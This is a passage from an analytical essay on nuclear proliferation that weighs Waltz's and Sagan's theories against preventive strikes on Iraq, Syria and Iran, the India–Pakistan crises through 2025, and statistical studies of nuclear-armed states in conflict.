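A state can also promise not to build the bomb, and inspectors can check whether it keeps that promise. Iran made this promise in 2015 and accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme. But the stronger side must also promise not to attack or restore sanctions once the other has given up its programme. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran agreement in 2018. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him.

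Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in *Known Unknowns*, a 2014 article, that a state is unlikely to start a programme that its rival is sure to notice and destroy, so preventive wars should mostly happen when the rival is unsure what the state is doing. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to end a nuclear programme that no longer existed.

### Waltz: too early or too late

Waltz divides the build-up into two stages. In the first, the state plainly cannot make a weapon yet, so an attacker need not fear a nuclear reply. But the state can resume work afterwards, so the attacker must be ready to strike again or to occupy the country. This means that r, the chance of a bomb after an attack, is almost as high as q, the chance without one. If an attack cuts the chance only from 60 to 55 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 5.

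Later, the attacker can no longer be sure that the state has no weapon. The lack of a test proves little, because the bomb dropped on Hiroshima was an untested design. Waltz pointed out that Egypt could not know whether Israel had zero, ten or twenty warheads, or how many days it would need to assemble one. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the state has a hidden weapon and would use it, and the attacker would lose 2,000 units as a result, the expected loss from attacking rises by 40 units, which is more than the attack in the first example could prevent.

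Governments have threatened preventive attacks more often than they have made them. In 1960 President Nasser of Egypt warned that he would have to attack if he were sure Israel was building a bomb. Waltz thought Britain and France were safer while they built up their nuclear forces because the Soviet Union had to take the American arsenal into account.

In his argument about the early stage, he undervalues delay. A programme that restarts after a strike may need ten years to recover, and by then the government may have fallen or changed its mind. There may also be a period when a strike is neither too early nor too late. Israel wanted to destroy Iraq's reactor before it contained radioactive fuel, since bombing it afterwards could have spread fallout over Baghdad. Israel's deadline therefore came well before Iraq could have had a weapon.

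### Sagan: what the officers wanted

Waltz thought soldiers might be more cautious than civilians. Sagan accepts that this may be true of military interventions in general, but gives five reasons to expect officers to favour preventive war more than civilians do. People who choose a military career and spend it preparing for war tend to think that war will come sooner or later, so they see sense in fighting while they are ahead. They learn to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, which leaves out diplomatic and moral harm. They like offensive, decisive operations, in which they choose the moment and the enemy has to react. They plan one step at a time, so they pay more attention to the war than to its aftermath. They also regard the aftermath as the politicians' job.

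Sagan takes his main evidence from the early Cold War. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the head of the US Air Force, sent the other service chiefs a memorandum called "The Coming National Crisis". He warned that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy the United States, whose survival would then depend on "the whims of a small group of proven barbarians". If measures short of general war had not removed the danger by then, he wanted the country to be ready for decisions that might lead to general war. Project Control, an Air War College study from 1953 and 1954, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with massive bombing unless it withdrew its troops from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China.

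The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were calmer. Their chairman, Admiral Arthur Radford, acknowledged in November 1954 that official policy ruled out preventive war. But he told the National Security Council that the Chiefs could guarantee a good outcome in a nuclear war only if it came before the Soviet Union had "atomic plenty".

President Eisenhower rejected preventive war. He doubted that war was inevitable, and he was appalled by the thought of having to run what was left of the Soviet Union. "Gain such a victory, and what do you do with it?" he asked a group of officers in June 1954. Sagan finds no sign that Eisenhower had moral objections. Truman had also rejected preventive war, and in 1950 he dismissed the commandant of the Air War College for recommending it to the press.

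Sagan does not claim that the United States came close to attacking, and his evidence is uneven. In a 1945 report that he counts as support for preventive war, the Joint Chiefs discussed striking when enemy forces were visibly massing, which is closer to preemption. Several civilians also favoured preventive war, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the mathematician John von Neumann and Truman's own navy secretary. Still, senior officers kept recommending it for years after the first Soviet test in 1949, although Waltz would expect even a rudimentary arsenal to discourage them.

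In the early 1960s the US Joint Chiefs thought that conventional bombing of China's nuclear sites was feasible, but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. State Department officials expected China to stay weak and cautious even with a bomb, and thought that an unprovoked attack would damage America's reputation. But civilians in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations were interested enough to ask whether Moscow would join an attack or at least tolerate one. The Soviet government would not cooperate, and fear of Soviet retaliation helped to end the idea.

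In 1969, after the border clashes with China, Soviet planners considered a similar attack. According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, wanted to get rid of the Chinese threat for good. Soviet aircraft practised bombing mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but the Politburo did not approve the plan. Sagan's chapter attributes this partly to an American nuclear alert, which suggested that Washington would oppose an attack. In a 2003 article with the historian Jeremi Suri, however, Sagan argued that Richard Nixon ordered the alert to frighten Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War, which would mean that any protection it gave China was unintended.

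### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Iranian planes had bombed the same site in September 1980 but did little damage. Waltz wrote soon after the Israeli attack that it would make Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more secretive about it. *Revisiting Osirak*, a 2011 article by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, largely supports his prediction in Iraq's case. It finds that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack, which led Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. The programme had to take a slower technical route, but Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon ten years later. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

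Israel's attack on Syria turned out better for Israel than its attack on Iraq had. On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. American intelligence later identified it as a nearly finished reactor of North Korean design. Syria cleared the ruins and has never rebuilt it. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later took over much of the surrounding province. If the reactor had survived the attack, it would probably have been shut down or in great danger by then. The attack did far more lasting harm to Syria's nuclear program than the earlier one did to Iraq's, because Syria depended on foreign help and had only one main facility. Iraq had money, its own scientists and a government that stayed in power long enough to use them.

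### Iran

Iran's programme was much larger than either of those. Iran denies that it wants the bomb. American intelligence agencies and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, say Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, but Israel contends that Iran secretly kept important parts of that work. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

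Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The attacks affected seven facilities containing nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board. ThePrint reported that the attacks destroyed one of Iran's three operating enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two. Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme.

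American intelligence agencies made a more modest estimate. Before the attacks they thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterwards in nine to twelve, a delay of about half a year, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. These figures are for how quickly Iran could build a bomb if it tried, so the actual delay can be longer. Iranian officials have said the damage stopped enrichment altogether, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

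On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first attacks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The day before, the IAEA had reported regular, unexplained activity at the bombed enrichment sites. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces mainly hit conventional military targets, while Israel hit several nuclear sites. Satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant at Khondab. In early May the American estimate of nine to twelve months had not changed. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, thinks Israel's killing of scientists may have set Iran back further, because "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed".

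The two sides agreed to a truce in April and signed a memorandum in June, but fighting has broken out again since July, according to Shorouk News. By late November 2026 the war had killed 23 American service members, by the Pentagon's count. Iran had also severely restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

The attacks also left outsiders without most of their knowledge of the programme. Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 they had access only to the Bushehr power plant and still could not say where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. Iran says it will not let them see the bombed sites until the war has ended for good and its other conditions have been met. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper,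 reported that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding those sites.

Much of the worry now concerns Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran's secretive facility* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Israel believes Iran has moved some of its enriched uranium and advanced centrifuges there. Satellite images can neither confirm nor rule out centrifuges at the site, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Iran : Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise* (2026). On 26 November Trump said he would hit the site if strikes resumed, although the United States had seen no real activity there.

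Waltz's account of the early stage fits Iran well. The attackers had to strike again within a year, and American officials considered sending ground troops to retrieve the uranium. But Iran has not visibly resumed its programme, and each year without a bomb counts in favour of the attacks. Whether the attacks reduced the long-term chance of an Iranian bomb depends on what Iran does with the missing uranium.

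### Soldiers or civilians

The actual attacks give Sagan much less support than the plans of the 1950s do. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin pushed for the raid on Osirak. The army's chief of staff supported him, but the heads of military intelligence and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, advised against it. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor. Bush declined, and Olmert sent Israeli aircraft instead. Around 2010 Benjamin Netanyahu and his defence minister wanted the option of attacking Iran, but the chief of staff and the head of the Mossad resisted. By 2025 Israel's senior officers supported an attack, but Netanyahu had wanted one for much longer.

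The American decision of 2026 fits Sagan's theory worst. For weeks, Trump pressed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to draw up plans. *Balancing act* (Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky) reports that Caine raised concerns in Pentagon meetings about the size of the operation and likely American casualties. He also could not predict what would follow if the United States overthrew the Iranian government. Sagan expects officers to neglect that question, which Eisenhower had put to his own officers. *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026) reports Trump's reply that Caine thought a war would be "easily won".

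Boot's *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously* notes that, according to press reports, Caine neither supported nor opposed the war. He also had a particular reason for caution, since a long campaign would use up munitions that the United States might need against China. The civilians were divided too, and Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner reportedly urged him to give diplomacy more time.

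Sagan could correctly reply that civilians control the military in Israel and the United States and make the final decision. But his remedy for preventive war is to strengthen civilian control, and in these cases elected leaders wanted to attack more than many of their advisers did. His evidence still shows that officers who think a much larger war is coming may favour preventive war, but it does not show that civilians can be relied on to stop one.

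### Where the attacks stopped

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and none had its nuclear facilities bombed while it was building them. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, but no country has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since its first test in 2006. Iraq fired missiles towards the Israeli reactor at Dimona in 1991, but Israel had had the bomb for over twenty years by then, so this was not an attempt to stop it from getting one.

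On the whole, attacks have stopped where nuclear retaliation became possible, as Waltz expected. States still planned them, though, and his rule is less reliable for the months just before a state has a weapon. Waltz thought a little uncertainty about hidden warheads would deter an attacker. In February 2026, Iran's attackers did not know the location of enough uranium for ten bombs. They attacked anyway, presumably because they were confident that Iran had not turned it into a weapon.

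Other influences on the decision to attack are hard to separate from the fear of retaliation. North Korea could shell Seoul long before it had a bomb, and China was too big to occupy. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. They found that states were more likely to attack or consider it when the two had fought before, when the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Governments therefore seem to consider who is getting the bomb as well as the risks of an attack. This also makes the effect of attacks harder to measure, because the states attacked are often the ones most determined to continue their programs.

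### Waltz's case for an Iranian bomb

In 2012 Waltz published *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* in Foreign Affairs. He considered whether Iran might give up its programme, stop just short of a weapon, or build one, and he thought the last outcome was the best. Israel was the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East, and he regarded this imbalance as the main source of the crisis. He argued that an Iranian bomb would restore a balance, and that neither state would dare to attack the other. He did not expect other countries in the region to follow, since they had not done so after Israel got the bomb.

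Iran moved close to a bomb without building one, and what followed supports part of Waltz's argument. He had warned that this might not satisfy Israel, which would fear it less than a real bomb and so would probably continue its sabotage and assassinations. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium helped provoke an attack that it could not deter. North Korea, which did build a weapon, has had no such war. On this reading, other governments will notice that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a weapon.

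Waltz compared a Middle East with an Iranian bomb to one without it, and said little about the transition between them. Any sign that Iran was assembling a weapon would probably have brought the attack sooner. His advice to let Iran finish depended on Israel and the United States accepting it, although by his own account both had reasons to fear an Iranian bomb.

It is also doubtful that a nuclear balance between Israel and Iran would have kept the peace. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in 2024, and many more in 2025 and 2026, even though Israel had the bomb and Iran did not. Most of this was retaliation, and Iran may have trusted Israel not to answer conventional missiles with nuclear ones. If both had been nuclear-armed, each government would have had only minutes to decide whether an approaching missile carried a nuclear warhead. Iran would also have had to hide its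 first few warheads from Israeli intelligence, which in June 2025 located many of Iran's senior commanders and nuclear scientists in their homes.

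## India and Pakistan as a test of both theories

Waltz and Sagan drew most of their evidence from the Cold War, whose main rivals were on opposite sides of the globe and claimed none of each other's land. India and Pakistan share a border. Both claim Kashmir, which a ceasefire line called the Line of Control divides between them, and they fought wars in 1947, 1965 and 1971. Their arsenals are small and their warning times short. If more states acquire nuclear weapons, many of them will probably be hostile neighbours with small arsenals, so India and Pakistan are a better guide to such states than the United States and the Soviet Union are.

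The pair also suits a test of Sagan's theory, because the military has much more power in Pakistan than in India. Sagan (2001) notes in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia* that Pakistan had been under direct military rule for almost half its existence, and that its army controlled the nuclear weapons even under elected governments. Benazir Bhutto, who was twice prime minister, said the army did not consult her before it ordered the assembly of Pakistan's first weapon during a crisis over Kashmir in 1990. In India, civilians long kept officers out of most nuclear decisions.

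### What each theory predicts

Waltz's theory predicts that neither country will threaten the other's heartland. He never thought nuclear weapons protected disputed land well, so small fights over Kashmir do not contradict him. But he also thought the bomb makes weak states especially cautious, and Pakistan is the weaker of the two. According to The National Interest, he added in the second edition of his book with Sagan that a small army becomes as good as a large one, since nobody can use a large army against a nuclear-armed state.

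Sagan expects officers to plan attacks without thinking through the consequences, and routines to reveal where weapons are. He also expects accidents and false alarms. He thinks deterrence will fail someday but does not say when, so a decade without a nuclear war between India and Pakistan counts only a little against his theory. Such a war would count heavily against Waltz's.

### Before the tests of 1998

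In the early 1980s senior Indian officers recommended bombing Pakistan's nuclear facility at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi's government considered the plan and rejected it. In late 1986 the Indian army began Brasstacks, an exercise in Rajasthan with about 250,000 troops, 1,500 tanks and live ammunition. Pakistan feared an invasion and moved its own forces. India responded by moving troops closer to the border. The crisis ended after the two prime ministers spoke by telephone and Pakistan's president visited India.

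The usual explanation of the Brasstacks crisis is that Pakistan misread an ordinary exercise. Sagan thinks India's army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, designed the exercise to provoke Pakistan and give India an excuse to destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. A senior associate of Sundarji said so, and General P. N. Hoon, who then commanded India's western army, wrote that Brasstacks was a plan for a fourth war and that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi did not know about it. These are colleagues' recollections from years later, but they would explain why the Indian army did not use the hotline when Pakistan asked what was happening.

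Rajiv Gandhi considered an attack on Pakistan in January 1987. A defence ministry adviser argued that there was "too much to lose", and that view prevailed. Waltz would expect such restraint even between rivals without finished arsenals.

### Kargil, 1999

India tested five nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan claimed six tests by the end of the month. The two countries were at war within a year, although Devin Hagerty, a political scientist who had studied the region closely, had in 1998 called it an ironclad law that "nuclear states do not fight wars with each other."

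In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near the Indian town of Kargil. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) reports that they took a strip of mountains 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten India's supply lines in Kashmir. India discovered them in May, increased its force there from fewer than ten infantry battalions to more than fifty by late July, and fought uphill at over 15,000 feet. More than 1,000 soldiers died, enough for Kargil to count as a war by the usual academic definition, a classification that is important to the statistical studies. In July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and promised to withdraw, and in October the army overthrew him.

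The planning for Kargil is Sagan's best evidence from the region. The army prepared the operation in late 1998, concentrating on surprise and giving very little thought to how India or foreign governments would react. Sharif apparently approved the crossing, though it is unclear how much the army had told him. At the height of the fighting, army leaders said there was "no chance" of a full-scale war, while Sharif said he was trying to avoid a nuclear one. Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and Indian officials believed that Pakistan had begun to alert its nuclear forces.

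Waltz could answer that Kargil stayed small, and a comparison with 1965 supports him. When Pakistan sent fighters into Kashmir that year, India responded by attacking across the international border. In 1999 it kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control, even though that meant frontal assaults with heavy casualties. Ganguly (2008), in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, argues that deterrence explains this restraint. But India prepared tanks and heavy artillery for a counter-offensive, and its prime minister told Washington that he might have to order attacks into Pakistan. If Sharif had held out for another month, India might have escalated as it did in 1965.

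### Mobilization, commandos and air strikes

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and sent about half a million troops to the border. Pakistan mobilized too, and close to a million soldiers faced each other at the peak. India came nearest to attacking after gunmen killed more than thirty people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at an army camp in Kashmir in May 2002. Under American pressure, Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, promised to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir, and India began to withdraw its forces in October. The armies never fought a battle, but several hundred Indian soldiers died, many of them in accidents with mines and vehicles.

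Ganguly counts this as another success for deterrence. Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, argues that the crises did harm later by pushing India towards a more aggressive military posture. Indian planners had found that moving the army took weeks, which gave foreign governments time to intervene, so they began to look for faster ways to strike.

India did not retaliate militarily after ten gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008. But in September 2016, after an attack at Uri killed 19 soldiers, Indian commandos raided across the Line of Control. In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama. India bombed a site near Balakot, in Pakistan proper rather than Kashmir, and Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter, captured the pilot and returned him two days later.

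India said the bombs at Balakot had killed many militants, but satellite images showed little damage, and nobody has confirmed any deaths there. In the deadliest confirmed event of those two days of air operations, Indian air defence crews mistakenly shot down one of their own helicopters, killing six airmen and a civilian.

### Visible missiles, false alarms and a launch by mistake

Sagan also draws evidence from the daily work of keeping the weapons. Pakistan tried to hide its M-11 ballistic missiles, but road crews at the Sargodha missile base built wide-turning roads and roundabouts outside the special garages, much as Soviet crews did at their missile silos. Elsewhere, Indian intelligence identified planned deployment sites from the military communication terminals nearby. At Kargil, Pakistan insisted that the fighters were local guerrillas, but some carried Pakistani military identity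 cards, and India intercepted a phone call in which Musharraf, then army chief, discussed the operation.

None of this means that India could have destroyed Pakistan's arsenal, since Pakistan could move its missiles.

India and Pakistan have also had false alarms and accidents. Just before Pakistan's tests in 1998, its intelligence officers told Sharif that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to bomb the test site. They may have misidentified a stray aircraft or invented the threat to get the hesitant prime minister to go ahead. In 1988 an ammunition dump exploded near Rawalpindi, and some Pakistani leaders briefly thought India had attacked. In January 2001 the manager of an Indian missile factory touched the start button while showing a short-range conventional missile to the country's top defence official. The missile launched and killed the factory's quality control officer.

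The most serious accident came on 9 March 2022, when India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. It flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile carried no warhead and hurt nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The Indian air force later dismissed three officers for not following procedure, the kind of remedy that Sagan distrusts.

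Pakistan protested but did not retaliate when India accidentally fired a missile into its territory in 2022, which is consistent with Waltz's theory. But Pakistan had good reason to wait, because there was no crisis at the time and a single missile was unlikely to be a first strike. Three years later India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan deliberately, and an accidental launch that week would have looked like part of the attack.

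### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of organizing the massacre, which Pakistan denied.

On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani Kashmir that it described as terrorist infrastructure. Two of them, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were in the Punjabi heartland, where India had not struck so deeply since 1971. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) gives the most careful early account of what followed. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets on the first day, and the evidence supports up to four. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, and both sent attack drones. As far as is known, no piloted aircraft crossed the border. Fewer than 200 people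 died, many of them in fighting along the Line of Control.

Both sides tried to limit the fighting. India avoided military targets on the first night and described its strikes as "non-escalatory". Nuclear threats were milder than in many earlier crises. But the two governments sometimes surprised each other, and each saw escalation in what the other probably meant as a proportionate reply.

By 10 May Indian missiles were hitting Pakistani airbases, including one near Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Sagan had warned about this kind of attack in 2001. He wrote that Indian officers were planning conventional strikes on airbases and that Indian strategists had not discussed the danger that Pakistan might feel it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Pakistan instead accepted a ceasefire on 10 May. The outcome fits Waltz's theory, but India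 ran the risk that Sagan had described.

The ceasefire broke down within hours, then settled into what *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* (Grare, 2025) calls an uneasy truce. According to an NDTV report relayed by the Russian site Mail.ru, Indian troops fought for about two hours on the Line of Control in July 2026, in the first serious incident since the ceasefire. By late November 2026 no crisis on the scale of 2025 had followed, but relations had not recovered. Pakistan had again renewed its airspace ban on Indian aircraft, which dated from the month of the massacre (Arab News, *Pakistan extends airspace ban on Indian aircraft until Dec. 24*, 2026).

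### Whether the bomb made Pakistan bolder

Many scholars explain this violence with the stability–instability paradox, which the American strategist Glenn Snyder described in 1965. If both sides have secure nuclear forces, neither is likely to start a nuclear war. A smaller war then becomes safer to start, because it probably won't turn nuclear.

The paradox worried NATO's members because they thought that the Soviet Union had the stronger army in Europe, and Soviet leaders might doubt that an American president would risk New York to save West Germany. The United States therefore tried to make escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe as a tripwire and put nuclear weapons where an invading army would overrun them unless somebody used them first.

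Kapur thinks South Asia reverses the Cold War pattern. The Soviet Union, which might have wanted to move borders, was the stronger side, while Pakistan, which does want to change them, is the weaker one. Around 2003 India had about twice as many combat aircraft (744 to 374) and active soldiers. If everyone were sure that a war would stay conventional, Pakistan could not risk provoking India, which would win a long war.

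Kapur's argument therefore requires some danger that a major Indian attack would lead to nuclear war. Suppose India would gain 10 by crushing Pakistan's army and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of escalation is below about 1 per cent. Pakistan can provoke India without being attacked in this way as long as India thinks the chance is higher. But the argument also requires that a small incursion be unlikely to turn nuclear straight away, because otherwise Pakistan would be deterred too.

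Both accounts predict small wars, so counting those wars can't show which account is right. It would help to know what Pakistani leaders were relying on, and what happens when India becomes less afraid of escalation. Under the ordinary stability–instability paradox, limited fighting should then become more common, whereas Kapur's account predicts that India will hit back harder and Pakistan will grow more careful.

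Kapur's evidence about Pakistani thinking comes from interviews in 2004. Bhutto told him that senior officers had believed India could not respond with conventional war "because we had nuclear deterrence". Jalil Jilani, a senior foreign ministry official, said a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand", which deterred India and gave other countries a stake in peace. Sagan, by contrast, thinks the Pakistani army believed that a stable nuclear balance let it attack with impunity. I find Kapur's interpretation more convincing, because a balance so stable that escalation was impossible would have left India free to invade.

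Pakistan tried to take Kashmir by force in 1947 and 1965, before it had nuclear weapons, which weakens Kapur's case somewhat. The Kashmiri revolt of the late 1980s also had local causes, as Kapur acknowledges, including rigged elections and the arrest of elected officials. Still, Pakistan had fought no war with India for 28 years before Kargil, and it began supporting the revolt on a large scale at about the time it became able to assemble a nuclear weapon.

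Indian leaders became less afraid after Kargil. George Fernandes, a former defence minister, told Kapur that a nuclear exchange would kill part of India's population but might wipe Pakistan out, so Pakistan would be very unlikely to start one. India's responses since 2016 have been bolder, as Kapur's account predicts. Militant violence has also fallen. *India: Residual Threat in J&K* (Kakkar 2026) counts four deaths among the security forces in Indian-administered Kashmir in 2026 up to 22 November, compared with 628 in 2001. This decline could reflect greater caution by Pakistan, but Kakkar credits arrests and the seizure of militants' property, and intelligence reports still describe hundreds of fighters waiting to cross.

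Snyder's stability-instability paradox may explain India's recent conduct at least as well as Kapur's argument does. In 2019 and 2025 India, the stronger state, sent missiles or aircraft across the border because it expected a limited strike to stay limited. Kapur's argument may still describe Pakistan's conduct in 1999.

### American mediation

The United States helped end most of these crises. President Bill Clinton gave Sharif political cover for his retreat from Kargil by promising to take a personal interest in Kashmir. American envoys carried Musharraf's promises to Delhi in 2002. The Stimson Center concludes that the United States played a major role in the final hours of the 2025 crisis and was the most effective mediator. But in India's version, given by its former defence chief, General Anil Chauhan, in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026),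 Pakistan asked for the ceasefire while India had more waves of strikes planned.

If the United States stopped the fighting, these crises are weaker evidence that deterrence works by itself. Ganguly rejects that explanation for India's restraint in 1999 because the same government had defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons the year before. Deterrence and mediation also work together, since a government that fears escalation is more willing to listen to a mediator.

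Mediation also complicates Sagan's argument. Pakistan's generals expected foreign governments to step in at Kargil and press India over Kashmir. They badly misjudged whose side those governments would take, but gambling on intervention is different from failing to think about the consequences. Sagan noted in 2001 that outside powers might restrain a crisis or tempt a weaker state to start one in the hope of rescue. *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from the British security think tank BASIC, describes the two governments as outsourcing the control of escalation to third parties. Other new nuclear rivals might not have a mediator to whom both would respond.

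### Whether the fighting is getting worse

| Crisis | What set it off | Force used | Deaths in the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 1999 | Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control | Ground and air war on the Indian side | Over 1,000 |
| December 2001–October 2002 | Attack on India's parliament | Mass mobilization, no battle | Several hundred, mostly accidents |
| September 2016 | 19 soldiers killed at Uri | Commando raid across the Line of Control | Disputed |
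| February 2019 | 40 paramilitaries killed at Pulwama | Air strikes by both sides, one dogfight | None confirmed from the air strikes; 7 in a helicopter India shot down by mistake |
| May 2025 | 26 people killed at Pahalgam | Missiles, drones, aircraft and artillery | Under 200 |

Kargil is still by far the deadliest of these crises, and the 2001–02 mobilization involved the most troops. But India has struck deeper and with more kinds of weapons each time since 2016. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, describes the 2025 conflict as the first large-scale air combat and exchange of missile and drone strikes between nuclear-armed states.

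India has also responded more strongly to attacks that killed fewer people. It used no force after 166 deaths in 2008, sent aircraft after 40 in 2019, and fired missiles into Pakistan's Punjabi heartland after 26 in 2025. The targets differed, and the killing of tourists in 2025 caused particular outrage, so death tolls are only a rough measure of the provocation. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, though the Stimson Center expects later crises to be more severe.

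Waltz could say that every escalation so far has stopped well short of threatening either country's survival. But neither government knows where the other's limit is, and each tends to take a safe ending as proof of its own firmness. After Kargil, Indian leaders concluded that threats of escalation had made Pakistan retreat, while Pakistan's generals concluded that Sharif had lost his nerve. Both countries declared victory after the fighting in 2025. Dean Rusk warned in 1961 that one of the quickest routes to a nuclear war is for both sides to be persuaded that neither will fight.

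## What the statistical studies find

Supporters of both Waltz and Sagan can find evidence for their views in the crises between India and Pakistan, and arguments from a single pair of states often have this problem. Some political scientists have therefore compared every pair of states in the world. Much of this work appeared in the April 2009 issue of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, though the most striking number in that issue turned out to be wrong by a factor of several million.

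### How the studies work

*Dyadic Models of Conflict*, an online teaching text, explains that in the usual design each observation is a pair of countries in a given year. India and Pakistan in 1965 are one observation, India and Pakistan in 1966 are another, and Denmark and Paraguay in 1966 are a third. A world of 150 states has 11,175 pairs, so a few decades of history produce several hundred thousand observations.

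The outcome may be a war, usually meaning at least 1,000 deaths in battle, or a militarized dispute, which can be as small as a threat or a display of force. Some researchers study crises instead. They then fit an equation of this form:

log-odds of conflict = α + βx + (controls)

Here x is 1 if both states have nuclear weapons and 0 otherwise, and β measures how much that changes the odds of conflict. If β is −0.7, the odds are about half what they would otherwise be. The controls typically include distance, alliances, trade, relative strength, whether both states are democracies, and how long they have been at peace. Without these controls, β might also reflect the effects of other factors, such as the long distance between France and China.

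States that seek nuclear weapons tend to be in dangerous places already, and statistical controls do not solve this problem. Pakistan, for example, began its weapons programme in earnest after losing the 1971 war with India. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000, finds that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. A simple comparison may therefore attribute hostility to nuclear weapons when the hostility came first.

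Studies of crises could also be biased in either direction, because a government that fears nuclear retaliation may never start a crisis. Those that do start one may care unusually strongly about the issue, which would make violence more likely, or they may pick only disputes too small to be dangerous.

### Nuclear-armed states in crises

In 2007, Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley published one of the first large studies of crises, using the International Crisis Behavior data set. They found that crises involving nuclear-armed states were more likely to end without violence, and that war became less likely as the number of such states in the crisis rose. The result held when they controlled for the participants' conventional strength.

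Asal and Beardsley cautioned that their findings do not suggest that adding nuclear-armed states to a crisis can prevent war, although the result seems to support Waltz. Their caution is justified because a third or fourth nuclear-armed participant in a Cold War crisis was often Britain or France, both allies of the United States. Adding an ally to one side is very different from adding a third state that is hostile to both.

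Two years later, Beardsley and Asal (2009) tried to deal with the selection problems directly. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and allowed for two kinds of selection. Even after these adjustments, the opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained about turning to violence. But having nuclear weapons made little difference to how often a state was in a crisis, and states with weapons programmes had more crises. The finding about programmes is consistent with the danger of preventive attack, although the same states might have had just as many crises without a programme.

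A companion article, *Winning with the Bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009), found that nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail in crises against non-nuclear states, and that such crises were much shorter than those between two non-nuclear states. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, by contrast, have found that nuclear weapons do little to help states coerce others. The two results may be compatible, because a state can prevail in a crisis by keeping what it already has, which is deterrence in Waltz's sense, and still be unable to force another state to give it anything more.

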